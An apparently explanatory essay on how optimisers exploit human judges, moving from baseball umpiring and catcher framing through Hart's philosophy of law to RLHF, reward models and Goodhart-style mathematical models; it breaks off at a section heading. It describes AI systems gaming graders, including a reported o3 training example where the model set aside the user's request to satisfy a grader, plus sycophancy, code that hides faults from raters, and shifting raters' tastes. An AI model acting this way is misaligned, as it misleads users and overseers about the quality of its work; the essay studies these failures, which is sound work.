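# Modelling the judge: how optimisers exploit human evaluators whose verdicts count as the truth

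## Norms, verdicts and agents that learn what a judge accepts

Many rewards depend on one person's decision about whether another has met a standard. Umpires decide whether a pitch was a strike, reviewers decide whether a journal should publish a manuscript, and paid raters decide which of two chatbot answers is better. Anyone who wants the reward can aim at the standard or at the decision. Usually the two coincide, but when they differ, someone who aims at the decision can win the reward without meeting the standard. This problem is much older than computers, and AI developers now face a version of it because they train language models on people's ratings.

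A baseball game in Miami on March 15, 2026 illustrates the difference between a rule and a judge's verdict. The United States led the Dominican Republic 2–1 in the ninth inning of a World Baseball Classic semifinal, and the Dominicans had the tying run on third base. Their batter, Geraldo Perdomo, had a full count: one more ball (a pitch outside the strike zone that he let pass) would put him on first base, and one more strike would end the game. Perdomo let Mason Miller's next pitch go and stepped toward his dugout, thinking it was a ball. Cory Blaser, the umpire behind home plate, called strike three. According to Newsday (2026), Perdomo said he knew the call was "100% wrong", while the American first baseman Bryce Harper said the call was all he cared about.

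*Strike Zone*, an entry in Major League Baseball's online glossary, defines the zone as the area over home plate from just below the batter's kneecap to the midpoint between his shoulders and the top of his uniform pants. Some part of the ball has to cross some part of the plate within that area. *2026 World Baseball Classic* (2026), a report on the game, cited the league's pitch tracking, which put the slider well below Perdomo's knees. On the broadcast, the former player Alex Rodriguez guessed that it was about four inches low, according to Awful Announcing. The US manager, Mark DeRosa, thought the ball had caught part of the zone, but he had just won the game on that pitch, and the tracking data deserve more weight than his impression.

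None of this could change the result. Under baseball's Rule 8.02(a), reproduced in Baseball Rules Academy's *8.02 Appeal of Umpire Decisions*, an umpire's judgement on balls and strikes is final. The tournament did not use the electronic challenge system that the major leagues introduced ten days later.

A *judge* is any person whose verdict sets the reward, such as an umpire, reviewer or rater. The *norm* is the standard the judge is meant to apply; for a baseball umpire, it is the written strike zone. The *verdict* is the judge's decision, which determines the reward even if it doesn't match the norm. An *optimiser* is anything that raises the rate of favourable verdicts, including a selection process, a training algorithm or an agent such as a catcher.

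When a norm is vague, a disputed verdict may not be a mistake. Defector pointed out that reasonable people may disagree about where to find the "hollow beneath the kneecap", the rulebook's lower limit of the strike zone. Judges also depart from norms in regular ways. *Everything you need to know about the new ABS Challenge System* (2026), the league's guide to its electronic system, describes the zone that umpires call in practice as rounder than the machine's rectangle and more lenient to pitchers. With two balls and two strikes, a common count, the umpires' zone covered 449 square inches and the machine's 443. The areas are close, but the rounder shape means that umpires tend to give strikes in some places and withhold them in others, and these errors are regular enough for somebody to learn.

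### How a catcher changes the call

DeRosa gave part of the credit for the last pitch to the framing of his catcher, Will Smith. *Catcher Framing*, in the league's glossary, defines framing as receiving a pitch in a way that makes the umpire more likely to call it a strike. Framing matters most within one ball's width of the zone's edge, where a pitch could be called a ball or a strike.

Josh Herzenberg, who has coached in the Los Angeles Dodgers' minor league system, explained the technique in FanGraphs' *The Art, Science, and Psychology of Catcher Framing*. The catcher gets his glove to the spot before the ball arrives and is already moving it toward the middle of his body when he catches the ball, which carries the ball toward the middle of the plate. On a low pitch, he raises the glove as he catches the ball. The movement has to be small and look natural.

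Herzenberg also suggested a game for training catchers. A catcher earns 10 points for getting a strike on a pitch that umpires call a ball 60% of the time, and loses 10 points if a pitch that they call a strike 60% of the time is called a ball. The score compares each call with umpires' past calls on similar pitches, not with the written strike zone, so a catcher maximises his points by maximising favourable verdicts.

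It is harder to know whether Smith's framing caused the Miami call. Deshpande and Wyner (2017), in *A hierarchical Bayesian model of pitch framing*, discussed two pitches that both missed the zone, one from Dallas Keuchel that was called a strike and one from Masahiro Tanaka that was called a ball. Keuchel's pitch passed much closer to the zone, so the different calls are little evidence that his catcher's framing mattered. As for the Miami pitch, Rodriguez remarked on air that low pitches were in Blaser's "hot zone". If so, Blaser might have called it a strike whoever was catching. To measure what framing is worth, statisticians need a great many pitches and a model that adjusts for location, umpire and many other factors.

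### Three ways to win a verdict

The plainest way to get a strike is to meet the norm, by throwing the ball through the zone.

An agent can also win a judge's acceptance by presenting good work clearly. Baseball umpires watch from the gap between the catcher's head and the batter, and the catcher's body can block their view of the far side of the plate. Herzenberg's FanGraphs article describes catchers who drop one leg out to the side and receive the ball lower so that the umpire can see the whole plate.

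The remaining way to win favourable verdicts is to exploit the judge, which means relying on the judge's errors or blind spots instead of meeting the norm. In baseball, for example, a catcher may catch a pitch outside the strike zone and move his glove inward so that the umpire calls a strike.

A rough way to tell clear presentation from exploitation is to check whether the technique also makes bad work look good. An umpire with a better view of the far edge should call both strikes and balls there more accurately, whereas a catcher's drifting glove makes both look like strikes.

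The test gives an awkward answer for a slider that clips the bottom of the zone. The ball keeps falling after it crosses the plate, so the catcher receives it lower than where it crossed, and an umpire who goes by the glove's position will miss the strike. If the catcher lifts his glove, the umpire makes the correct call, but partly because of a misleading cue. Sheryl Ring, a litigation attorney, allowed for such cases in FanGraphs' *Is Pitch-Framing Cheating?* She argued that the worst framers make strikes look like balls, so framing has to include making strikes look like strikes.

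The catcher exploited nobody on that pitch, because it met the norm. But he lifts his glove in the same way for a slider that passes an inch too low, and he often can't tell which of the two he is catching. It is therefore easier to identify exploitation in a single verdict than in a technique. The same glove movement keeps some true strikes from being called balls and gets some balls called strikes, so the harm it does depends on how often each happens. Exploitation in this sense doesn't imply cheating. Ring found nothing in the rules about how a catcher must move his glove, and concluded that framing is legal.

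### Blind selection and explicit modelling

An optimiser can come to exploit a judge without anybody having thought about the judge. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of anecdotes about machine learning systems, gives the example of a household robot whose reward depends on how little clutter is visible. Such a robot might hide things under tables and in the wrong cabinets. It could end up doing so in two quite different ways.

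Under *blind selection*, the training procedure tries many variations of behaviour and keeps whatever scores well. In some runs the robot happens to push a toy under a table, the score goes up, and the procedure makes that behaviour more common. Neither the robot nor the procedure represents the owner or where the owner looks. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) cites an extreme case of blind selection from earlier work on evolved hardware. An evolutionary search was supposed to produce a circuit with its own oscillator, but it produced one that picked up radio signals from nearby computers. The search kept the circuit because it passed the test, though the circuit had no beliefs about how engineers would test it.

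*Modelling the judge* means predicting what the judge will accept and choosing actions based on that prediction. A robot that does this would predict that its owner glances at the floor and rarely opens the cabinets, so it would put the toy in a cabinet. Baseball clubs model their judges openly. Herzenberg wrote that by the time umpires reach the upper minor leagues, clubs have enough data on their calls to know their tendencies. Such knowledge is not exploitation in itself. A catcher who knows that an umpire misses strikes on the far edge can give him a better view of that edge.

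Greater capability helps with both blind selection and modelling the judge, but there are reasons to expect it to matter more for modelling. Blind selection can find a judge's errors only when some candidate stumbles into them, and every attempt has to be scored. More capable candidates will try a wider range of things, though running more trials has some of the same effect. An agent that models its judge relies on accurate predictions, and prediction is a large part of capability. A better predictor needs fewer verdicts to work out a judge's habits. It can apply what it has learned to a judge it has never met, and it can exploit a blind spot that no earlier reward pointed to. It can also do sloppy work only when the judge is careless, which makes a careful judge's spot checks a poor guide to the rest of its work.

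This argument about mechanisms has a limit, because capability also makes the norm easier to meet. A pitcher with perfect control has little need of a catcher who frames pitches well, and a programmer who can write correct code quickly gains little by disguising bad code. Whether a more capable agent exploits its judge more will depend on which takes less effort, meeting the norm or exploiting the judge, and that will vary from task to task.

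### Where the human verdict enters RLHF

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) survey the method for statisticians in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

Developers start with a language model trained to predict the next word in a large body of text. They train it further on human-written answers so that it responds to instructions in roughly the right style. The result is the first version of the *policy*, which is the model under training, seen as a rule for choosing outputs.

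Raters next compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. In an example that Liu and colleagues take from a public dataset, the prompt asks who the president of South Africa is. One answer is "Jacob Zuma". The other names Cyril Ramaphosa, adds that political positions can change, and advises the reader to check a current source. The rater preferred the second. The dataset records that choice, which doesn't show whether the rater knew the right name or just liked the more careful tone.

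Developers then fit a *reward model*, which predicts the raters' choices and stands in for them during the rest of training. It is usually a language model with its last layer swapped for one that outputs a single number, the score r. The usual assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry–Luce model, ties scores to choices:

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% probability of being preferred by a rater. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring answer's probability to about 73%, and a lead of three points raises it to about 95%. Fitting the reward model means adjusting its scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. Only differences between scores matter, so adding ten points to every answer would not change the probabilities.

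In the last step, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to raise its score. The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The quantity it tries to maximise is

average reward − τ × (divergence from the reference model)

where the reference model is typically the policy as it stood before this step, the divergence measures how far the two models' probabilities for answers have moved apart, and τ sets how heavily that counts. Developers include the penalty because, as Liu and colleagues explain, a policy that drifts too far may exploit weaknesses of the reward model instead of improving. The penalty limits the distance that the policy can travel. It contains nothing about the norm.

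Human raters compare answers, and the reward model extends their verdicts to answers that no rater has seen. This can go wrong in two ways. The reward model may mispredict the raters. Skalse and colleagues cite earlier work on Atari video games that found many cases of programs exploiting a learned reward model. Or the reward model may predict the raters perfectly while the raters are wrong. If they regularly prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, a reward model that predicts them accurately gives the confident wrong answer the higher score, and successful training produces more answers like it. Fresh ratings from the same people could expose the first fault but not the second, because the raters would repeat their mistake.

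RLHF also falls between blind selection and modelling. Developers deliberately build the reward model as an explicit model of the judge, but the policy can learn to score higher on it blindly, through reinforcement of rewarded answers, without any internal representation of a rater.

### Reward hacking, reward-seeking and sycophancy

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking its target once people start optimising the measure. Skalse and colleagues note that the law is usually attributed to a 1975 work by Goodhart. Three narrower terms, which writers often conflate, describe how this happens in AI systems.

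*Reward hacking* is getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend. In a well-known case, a program playing a boat-racing game spun in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the track. The term describes an outcome and implies nothing about what the program believed, since blind selection is enough to produce that outcome.

An agent is *reward-seeking* when it bases its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards. The *grader* is the person, reward model or program that assigns the score. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) tests for reward-seeking by giving models opposite beliefs about a grader and comparing what they do. It includes an example from a training run of OpenAI's o3 model, before any safety training. The user asked for an odd number, but metadata in the prompt revealed that the grader rewarded even ones, and the model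 explicitly set the request aside to satisfy the grader. Reward-seeking need not lead to bad outputs. If the grader had rewarded odd numbers, the same disposition would have produced what the user wanted, and the output would have given no hint of reward-seeking.

*Sycophancy* is telling people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or good advice. For example, a chatbot might tell a user that their business plan is promising when its costs exceed its revenue on every line. The term describes the answer, whatever its cause. The answer is also reward hacking if raters rewarded flattery during training while the developers wanted honest advice. It is reward-seeking only if the model flatters because it expects a grader to reward flattery. The compliment alone is not enough to establish this, because a model that flatters out of habit could write the same sentence.

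## Whether a final verdict is also a true one

An optimiser can exploit a judge's errors only if the judge can make them, and some people deny that an umpire can. *Why Jim Joyce Wasn't Wrong* (Griffioen, 2015) opens with an old baseball joke in which three umpires describe their work. One calls pitches as he sees them and another calls them as they are. The last says, "Until I calls 'em, they ain't." If he is right, Mason Miller's slider in Miami became a strike when Cory Blaser called it one. Blaser could not have got the call wrong, so Geraldo Perdomo had no mistake to complain about and Will Smith's glove can't have fooled anyone. Someone could likewise argue that chatbot raters always choose the better answer, because the better answer is by definition the one they choose.

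### Hart's game with a scorer

H.L.A. Hart, a British philosopher of law, answered a similar claim about courts in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, the seventh chapter of *The Concept of Law*. A supreme court has the last word on what the law is. Telling it that it got a case wrong changes nobody's rights, so it is tempting to conclude that the law is simply whatever the court says. Hart thought this ran two ideas together. He separated them by considering a game whose players keep score themselves and later appoint an official scorer. Step by step, the argument goes like this:

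1. Before there is a scorer, the players apply a scoring rule. A player who honestly states the score is trying to apply that rule, and is not predicting what anybody else will say.
2. The players then adopt a finality rule, under which nobody can challenge the scorer's rulings. From then on, only the scorer's statements count toward the result.
3. The finality rule leaves the scoring rule as it was. The scorer has a duty to apply the scoring rule as well as he can.
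4. The scoring rule is vague in places, and there the scorer has to choose. It also has a core of settled meaning, which he is not free to depart from.
5. A ruling that goes against this core is therefore wrong, even though it stands.

The scorer's rulings are final, meaning that nobody can overturn them within the game, but they are not infallible. If the scorer records a run when the batsman never moved, the run counts, but the scorer has still misapplied the rule. Allowing appeals doesn't remove the problem, because the final appeal is also decided by someone who can make mistakes.

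Hart contrasted this with a game he called *scorer's discretion*, in which the only scoring rule is that the score is whatever the scorer says. A player who states the score in that game can only be guessing what the scorer will say. It makes no sense to ask whether the scorer got it right, since there is no other rule to check his ruling against. In an ordinary game, "the score is what the scorer says it is" is true only in the sense that the scorer settles the result, because the game also has other rules for scoring.

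The argument depends on the claim that rules have a settled core. Hart argued that a rule can bind the person applying it even if nobody can list all its exceptions in advance, which a sceptic might deny. His example was that people break a promise to visit a friend when someone else is dangerously ill, and this doesn't show that promises never bind. Similarly, a pitch over the batter's head is a ball on any reading of baseball's rulebook, though an umpire who calls a strike at the vague lower edge of the strike zone has made a choice within the rule. Exploitation through error requires a verdict that contradicts the settled core, so the vaguer the norm, the harder it is to say that anyone exploited an error.

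Hart also accepted that if bad rulings became frequent, or if the scorer gave up the scoring rule, the players would either stop accepting his rulings or find themselves playing scorer's discretion. Hart did not say how frequent the bad rulings would have to be. Bordner's *Why You Don't Have to Choose between Accuracy and Human Officiating* (2019) reports that major league umpires missed more than 34,000 ball and strike calls in 2018. Even with that many errors, baseball had not become scorer's discretion, because the league was using pitch tracking in every ballpark to evaluate the umpires, and in scorer's discretion it would have had nothing to evaluate them against.

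The rounder zone that umpires call in practice is a harder case. If players, clubs and the league all came to treat that zone as the right one, it would become the standard, and a pitch through the corner of the rulebook's zone would be a ball. Under Hart's test, the rulebook's zone remains the standard as long as people still criticise umpires for calling that pitch a ball.

### Two balls hit with sticky bats

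Baseball's pine tar cases are another reason to distinguish finality from truth. On July 24, 1983, George Brett of the Kansas City Royals hit a ninth-inning home run that put his team 5–4 ahead of the New York Yankees. The Yankees' manager pointed out that Brett had pine tar, a sticky substance that improves the grip, more than 18 inches up his bat. The umpires measured the bat, ruled the hit an illegally batted ball, and called Brett out, which ended the game as a 4–3 Yankees win.

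The Royals could protest. Belliotti (2012) explains in *Billy Martin and Jurisprudence* that a team could appeal to the league president if umpires had misapplied a rule, but not if they had misjudged a fact, such as whether a pitch was a strike. The president overruled the umpires. He had reasoned in an earlier case that too much pine tar didn't necessarily make a hit illegal, because pine tar doesn't help the ball travel.

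In July 1975, umpires called the Yankees catcher Thurman Munson out for the same offence after he hit a single that would have scored a run. His manager failed to lodge the immediate protest that the rules required. The out stood, and the Yankees lost 2–1.

By the president's reasoning, both outs were mistakes, but one became final because a manager missed a deadline. If finality made verdicts true, the manager's silence would have settled whether a sticky bat makes a hit illegal, which is hard to believe. Belliotti also cannot show that the umpires were wrong about Brett just by citing the president's decision, since that decision was also final and could have been mistaken. He argues instead from the wording of the rules and from precedent.

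### Holmes's bad man

A person facing a judge may not care whether the verdict is true. In *The Path of the Law* (1897), Oliver Wendell Holmes advised anyone who wanted to know the law and nothing else to look at it as a "bad man" would. The bad man wants to know what the courts of Massachusetts or England are likely to do to him, and has no interest in whether the law is reasonable or just. Holmes said he largely agreed, and defined the law as "prophecies of what the courts will do in fact, and nothing more pretentious".

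On this view, he argued, a duty to keep a contract is a prediction that you will have to pay damages if you don't keep it. He also asked how a fine differs, for the bad man, from a tax of the same amount, and could find only two minor legal doctrines that depended on the difference.

Holmes denied that this was cynicism. He called the law the "external deposit of our moral life" and asked his audience to imagine themselves indifferent to morality only while learning the law. Luban (1997), in *The Bad Man and the Good Lawyer*, thinks Holmes's taste for radical rhetoric led him to overstate the conclusions he meant to establish. A lawyer can follow Holmes's advice to study law by predicting courts without accepting his definition of law as nothing more than those predictions, and only the definition conflicts with Hart.

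Bryce Harper took the bad man's view in Miami when he said the call was all he cared about. Perdomo, however, said the call was wrong. If his claim that the pitch was a ball had been a prediction of Blaser's call, he would have had to admit that the call proved him wrong. In Hart's terms, he was applying the strike zone unofficially, as players did before there were umpires.

The bad man's stance is a coherent one for players, though. A catcher who trains on Herzenberg's scoring game, which awards points for beating umpires' past calls, adopts that stance during the drill. Hart himself thought that where a rule is vague, a guarded prediction is often the most useful thing a lawyer can offer.

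But the bad man's predictions depend on other people not being like him. Hart compared predicting a court with predicting that a chess player will move her bishop diagonally, which is reliable because she accepts the rule and follows it. Similarly, a catcher can predict most calls from the rulebook because umpires are trying to apply it, and he needs a separate model of the umpire only for the places where the umpire departs from it. Even an optimiser with no regard for the norm therefore has a reason to learn it, since the norm is a good first guess at what the judge will do, and exploitation might succeed where that guess is wrong.

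A judge can't reach a verdict by predicting what it will be. Suppose Blaser, the umpire, decides whether a pitch is a strike by predicting his own call. He can make either prediction come true by calling the pitch that way, so neither gives him a reason to choose one call over the other. He has to look at something else, such as where the ball went. Hart similarly argues that a court's own statements of the law can't be predictions of what courts will do. In his view, the judges are either covering up an unlimited discretion or stating rules that they accept as standards.

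A judge can coherently predict someone else's verdict. A trial judge can ask how an appeal court would rule, and a rater whose pay depends on agreeing with other raters can guess what they will choose. But somebody eventually has to read the answers and apply a standard to them. If all the raters in a group are guessing one another's choices, they might settle on always choosing the longer answer, even if each of them privately thinks it is worse.

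RLHF has such a division of labour built in. The reward model uses only the bad man's method of predicting verdicts. This is coherent because the raters have a different job, which is supposed to be deciding which answer is better. If they choose whatever they expect the reward model to favour, nobody in the process is applying the norm any longer.

### What an umpire's call makes so

Hart wrote about scorers to explain courts, but Harry Collins, a sociologist at Cardiff University, has asked directly where umpires get their authority. In his account, an umpire's call settles what happened for the purposes of the game, so a batter who is called out has to leave the field. Umpires could also claim to deserve this power, because they usually had a better view than anybody else and the experience to make sense of it.

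Television replays left umpires with the final say but weakened their claim to deserve it. In the abstract of a 2010 paper, available on Cardiff University's *Hawk Eye Debate* page, Collins argued that replays let viewers and commentators make sound judgements too, so they now question umpires with good reason. He concluded that sports should use technology sparingly, to keep decisions just, and that justice isn't the same as accuracy. *How should referees use technology in football?* (2010) adds his concern that some decision aids are less accurate than they look, which produces "false transparency".

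One of Collins's examples shows how far his view can depart from Hart's. A hard-hit tennis ball touches the back edge of the line, skids, and bounces up beyond it. People see it as out, even in replays, and only a ball-tracking system calculates that it touched the line. Collins argues that if everybody always sees such a ball as out, nobody feels an injustice and the ball is out for all practical purposes. Hart's argument implies that the call was wrong if the tracker is right, because the rule is about where the ball landed.

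This may be a matter of taste for sports fans, but it is more serious when somebody is trying to fool the official. Collins was writing about honest mistakes, and about instruments whose makers present estimates as exact. If we applied his standard to an optimiser that learns what observers can't see, perfectly hidden exploitation would leave no injustice to correct, because nobody would feel cheated. So accuracy is the better standard when the judge faces somebody who gains from her mistakes.

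Philosophers of sport have made related replies to Collins. Royce (2012), whom Bordner quotes, says that referees do have to decide what to do, but that we expect them to decide partly by discovering what happened. Bordner stresses that people are free to choose the criteria. A sport could adopt coarser rules that human officials would find easier to judge. But once it has chosen a rule, an official who misapplies it has made a mistake.

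Griffioen resists this. Her main case is a June 2010 game in which Armando Galarraga, a pitcher for the Detroit Tigers, had retired the first 26 batters and needed one more out for a perfect game. Jim Joyce called the next runner, Jason Donald, safe at first base. Video footage outraged fans, and Joyce apologised to Galarraga in tears. On an account Griffioen attributes to the philosopher J.S. Russell, Joyce's call was a false report that Donald had beaten the ball, but it also made Donald officially safe.

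Griffioen doubts that "really safe" and "officially safe" can be separated so neatly. Both depend on the institution of baseball, and the umpire's call allowed Donald to stay on base. She defends what she calls *restricted umpire voluntarism*, the view that a call at least partly makes the play what it is.

She is right that the call not only went into a scorebook but also changed what the players were allowed to do next. But it doesn't follow that the call created the fact Joyce was supposed to report, which was whether the runner reached the base before the ball did. If it had, Joyce's apology would be hard to understand, because he would have had nothing to be sorry for except other people's disappointment. Griffioen takes a distinction from the philosopher J.L. Austin that fits the case better. "It is yours" is a finding, and "You shall have it" is an order. An official can issue both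 at once, and the order takes effect even if the finding is false.

### Correct code and preferred jokes

The questions that developers put to raters can be sorted by the kind of verdict they call for. An *evidential verdict* reports a fact that holds independently of the verdict, so it can be wrong. A *constitutive verdict* creates the fact it states. Bordner's discussion of Pluto contains an example of each. Astronomers could have been mistaken when they measured Pluto's size. But when the International Astronomical Union adopted a new definition of "planet" in 2006, Pluto stopped being one because of that decision.

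"Is this code correct?" calls for an evidential verdict. Suppose a program should return the average of any list of numbers, or zero for an empty list, but it crashes when the list is empty. The program is still incorrect even if a rater marks it as correct. "Which joke do you prefer?" calls for a constitutive verdict. The rater might press the wrong button, or claim to prefer the cleverer joke because the other one embarrasses her. But if she answers sincerely and carefully, an expert in comedy can't overrule her about which joke she preferred.

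Both answers may be equally final, in the sense that they will be in the training data and nobody will check them, so finality can't be what separates the two questions. Shiner (2011), in *Hart on Judicial Discretion*, discusses a distinction by the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin that makes the same point. People sometimes say that an official has discretion and mean only that nobody can reverse her decision, which is different from having no standard to follow. A sergeant whose lieutenant orders him to take the five most experienced men on patrol can get it wrong, whether or not anyone reviews his choice. If the lieutenant tells him to pick any five men, he might choose foolishly, but any five he picks will satisfy the order.

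An optimiser can exploit the two kinds of verdict in different ways. With code, a model can win approval by writing programs whose faults the rater won't notice, such as programs that handle every example in the user's request but fail on other inputs. This exploits the rater's error, which anybody can demonstrate by running the program on an empty list, even if the rater never finds out.

With the jokes, the model has no such error to exploit. If it finds a joke that the rater likes better, it has done its task. Its only other way to win more of her sincere approval is to change what she likes. It might tell so many puns that she grows fond of them, or open with flattery that puts her in a generous mood. If she then really does enjoy the next pun more, her verdict is true, but the model has met the standard by changing it.

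If a model's puns change a rater's taste so that she comes to like them, her verdict contains no mistake, and whether the change is objectionable depends on some further standard. That standard could be what she liked before, what she would choose if she knew what the model was doing, or what she thinks the next morning. These can conflict, and none is obviously the right one. People often come to enjoy difficult music because somebody patiently played it to them, and few would call that exploitation. Evidence is also harder to collect, because comparing the rater with similar people who hadn't heard the puns might show that her taste had changed, but not whether the change was bad for her.

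The same rating can settle the truth for one purpose and be only evidence of it for another. A rater's answer may settle whether she finds a joke funny, but developers seldom care about one rater's sense of humour. They use her answer to estimate what millions of users will enjoy, and that estimate can be badly wrong. If the raters are unusually fond of puns, a model might learn to fill its answers with them. The raters have made no mistake, but the developers have if they assumed that users share the raters' taste.

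The usual sort of question in RLHF, "Which answer is better?", doesn't make clear whether the rater should say which answer she likes or which is correct. If the rater who compared the two answers about South Africa's president was saying which she liked, she can't have been wrong about that, but her choice is then no evidence about who the president is. Sycophancy raises the same ambiguity, since a user can enjoy an answer that gives him bad advice.

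### A cricket umpire's doubt and a teacher's grade

Some verdicts depend on both the facts and the judge's state of mind. *A Sporting Dilemma and Its Jurisprudence* (Lenta and Beck, 2006) describes a dilemma that arises in cricket because a batsman is not out unless the umpire is certain that he is. A ball hits the batsman's leg, which stops it from hitting the stumps, and a fielder then catches it before it touches the ground. The umpire isn't sure whether the ball touched the bat first. If it did, the batsman is out caught; otherwise he is out leg before wicket, for blocking the stumps with his leg. He must be out one way or the other, but the umpire can't be certain of either and has to say "not out".

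In a simpler case, the ball brushes the bat, a fielder catches it, and the batsman rubs his arm as though it had hit him there. The umpire becomes unsure and gives him not out, which is the correct decision given that doubt. But the batsman produced the doubt by misleading the umpire about what the ball hit. He has exploited an error, even though the umpire followed the rule about doubt exactly. When a rule refers to what the judge believes, a correct verdict does not therefore rule out exploitation, and one also has to ask how the judge came to that belief.

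An essay grade mixes fact and preference more thoroughly. Suppose a history teacher gives up to ten marks for accuracy and evidence, five for the argument, and five for how much she enjoyed reading the essay. A student who invents a quotation and hopes she won't look it up is relying on her to make a mistake. If he notices that she enjoys dry humour and includes some, he earns the enjoyment marks fairly. But if he spends the term making her fond of his style, he changes the preference that those marks record.

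The marks for argument are the most likely to cause disagreement. One good teacher might give an essay three and another might give it four, but Dworkin's examples, as Shiner reports them, suggest that the grade is not only a matter of taste. A boxing referee who must award a round to the more aggressive fighter has to use judgement, but he is still bound by a standard. Likewise, the teacher has some freedom between three and four, but she makes a mistake if she gives five to an essay with no argument in it.

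A rough way to sort the marks is to ask which ones the teacher would take back if she learned what had influenced her. She would take back the marks for evidence if she discovered that the quotation was invented. She would have no reason to take back the marks for enjoyment if she learned that the jokes had won them, because those marks were meant to reward jokes she enjoyed. But she might also discover that the jokes had put her in a good mood and made her less careful about the footnotes. The student would then have used something she really liked to get an error past her. The test is imperfect, since people don't always admit what influenced them, but it can reveal this kind of side effect, which can't be seen from the grade alone.

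A single grade of 17 out of 20 doesn't show why the evaluator gave it, and neither does a rater's click on the "better" of two answers. Developers who see approval rise can't tell whether the model's answers have become more accurate, more enjoyable, or enjoyable enough that raters check them less carefully. Separate scores for accuracy and enjoyment would help, but only to the extent that raters still check whether an answer is true while they are enjoying it.

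## Mathematical models of optimising a judge's approval

A judge's approval may rise partly because the work improves and partly because the judge makes errors. A few simple models show how the split depends on which errors the judge makes and how the optimiser can exploit them. The models all treat quality as a fact separate from the score, so they apply to evidential verdicts, such as whether code is correct, but not to a rater's report of which joke she prefers.

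### Picking the best of 100

Suppose 100 students enter an essay contest, and the judge gives each essay a score equal to its quality plus an error. Quality and error are independent, and each follows a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The errors are therefore as large as the real differences between essays, but the judge has no bias for or against good ones. The highest score wins. The winner's expected quality takes three steps to work out:

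1. The variances of independent quantities add, so scores have a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41.
2. The largest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 2.51. The winning score therefore averages √2 × 2.51, or about 3.55.
3. Quality and error contribute equally to the spread of scores, so on average each makes up half of any given score. The winner's expected quality is about 1.77, and so is the expected error in her score.

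The judge's errors average zero over all the essays, but on average she overrates the winner, because choosing the highest score favours essays that she happened to score too high. This is blind selection, and it exploits her errors even though nobody tried to fool her.

The contest still chose a better essay than average. The winner's quality is 1.77, compared with 0 for an average essay, though a perfect judge would have found one of about 2.51. With 10,000 essays, the winning score rises to about 5.45 and the winner's quality to 2.72. Both the overestimate and the quality have grown, so a growing gap between score and quality doesn't prove that further selection is doing harm. A judge who understood the model could correct the overestimate by halving every score.

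Larger errors by the judge raise the winning score but lower the winner's quality. If the errors were twice as large, the winning score among 100 essays would rise to about 5.61, while the winner's quality would fall to 1.12.

These results depend heavily on the judge's errors being independent of quality. The larger errors might instead have a correlation of −0.5 with quality, perhaps because careful writers hedge and the judge dislikes hedging. Her tendency to overrate bad essays would then exactly cancel the advantage of good ones. Her scores would contain no information about quality, and the winner would be no better than average however many essays there were. With a stronger negative correlation, the winner would be worse than average.

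### When errors have heavy tails

Normally distributed errors are rarely extreme. An error above 5 would occur about once in 3.5 million essays. A *heavy-tailed* distribution produces extreme values much more often, because the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, studied an optimiser that accepts only candidates whose scores exceed a threshold. They proved that if the error in the scores is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail than quality does, raising the threshold far enough brings the average quality of accepted candidates back down to that of unselected ones. If the error's tail is light enough and quality has no upper limit, average quality instead grows without limit as the threshold rises.

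Suppose quality is still standard normal, but the probability of an error above x is 1/(2x³) for any x above 1, with negative errors equally common. For a high threshold t, the average quality of accepted candidates is then roughly 3/t, which is about 0.3 at a threshold of 10 and 0.03 at 100. With normal errors, it would be about 5 at a threshold of 10.

When quality and error are both normally distributed, a score of 10 usually requires both to be high, since either alone is extremely unlikely to reach 10. With the heavy-tailed errors, one candidate in 2,000 has an error above 10 regardless of its quality, so most candidates with such scores are ordinary ones that the judge greatly overrated. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) reports that, for some families of distributions, making the error's tail heavier relative to the goal's turns optimisation from useful to useless and then to harmful.

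Developers rely on RLHF's divergence penalty to limit such damage, but Kwa and colleagues showed that it may not help when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed. Suppose the reward model mistakenly gives one answer in a million a score of 1,000. A policy that gives this answer once in a thousand times raises its average score by about 1, with a divergence of only 0.006. Raising the average of a standard normal score by 1 requires a divergence of at least 0.5. So the penalty does little to prevent a policy from exploiting a rare and enormous error.

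To test whether real reward models make such errors, Kwa and colleagues sampled scores from two open reward models, the larger with 7 billion parameters, and also searched for inputs with unusually high scores. The results were mostly consistent with light tails, though one set of plots was ambiguous. They measured the spread of scores, which is only indirect evidence about errors. Their reassuring result for light tails also requires error and quality to be independent, which they noted is probably not true in practice.

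A human rater who chooses between two answers can't give either one an extreme score, so heavy tails are more of a worry for the reward model than for the rater. But bounded scores can also mislead. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) works out an exact example with a few possible outputs, where the optimiser draws n outputs and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The proxy overrates two rare, poor outputs. As n grows, the average true reward rises from 0.31 to about 0.68, because the proxy is a decent guide to the common outputs. It then falls towards 0.10, because a large enough sample nearly always contains the worst of the overrated outputs.

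Neither success on small samples nor a positive correlation between score and quality is enough to show that selection works reliably. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three outputs whose true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 and whose proxy scores are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. The third output is rare, so the proxy correlates with acceptability across ordinary outputs, but an optimiser that maximises the proxy chooses this output, which is the worst of the three. *Whether or Where?* (2026) proposes an audit that compares score rankings with labelled outcomes to decide how many candidates to select from. The audit requires trusted labels, which are hardest to get when the judge's verdict is the only available measure of quality.

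### How much optimisation a set of ratings can support

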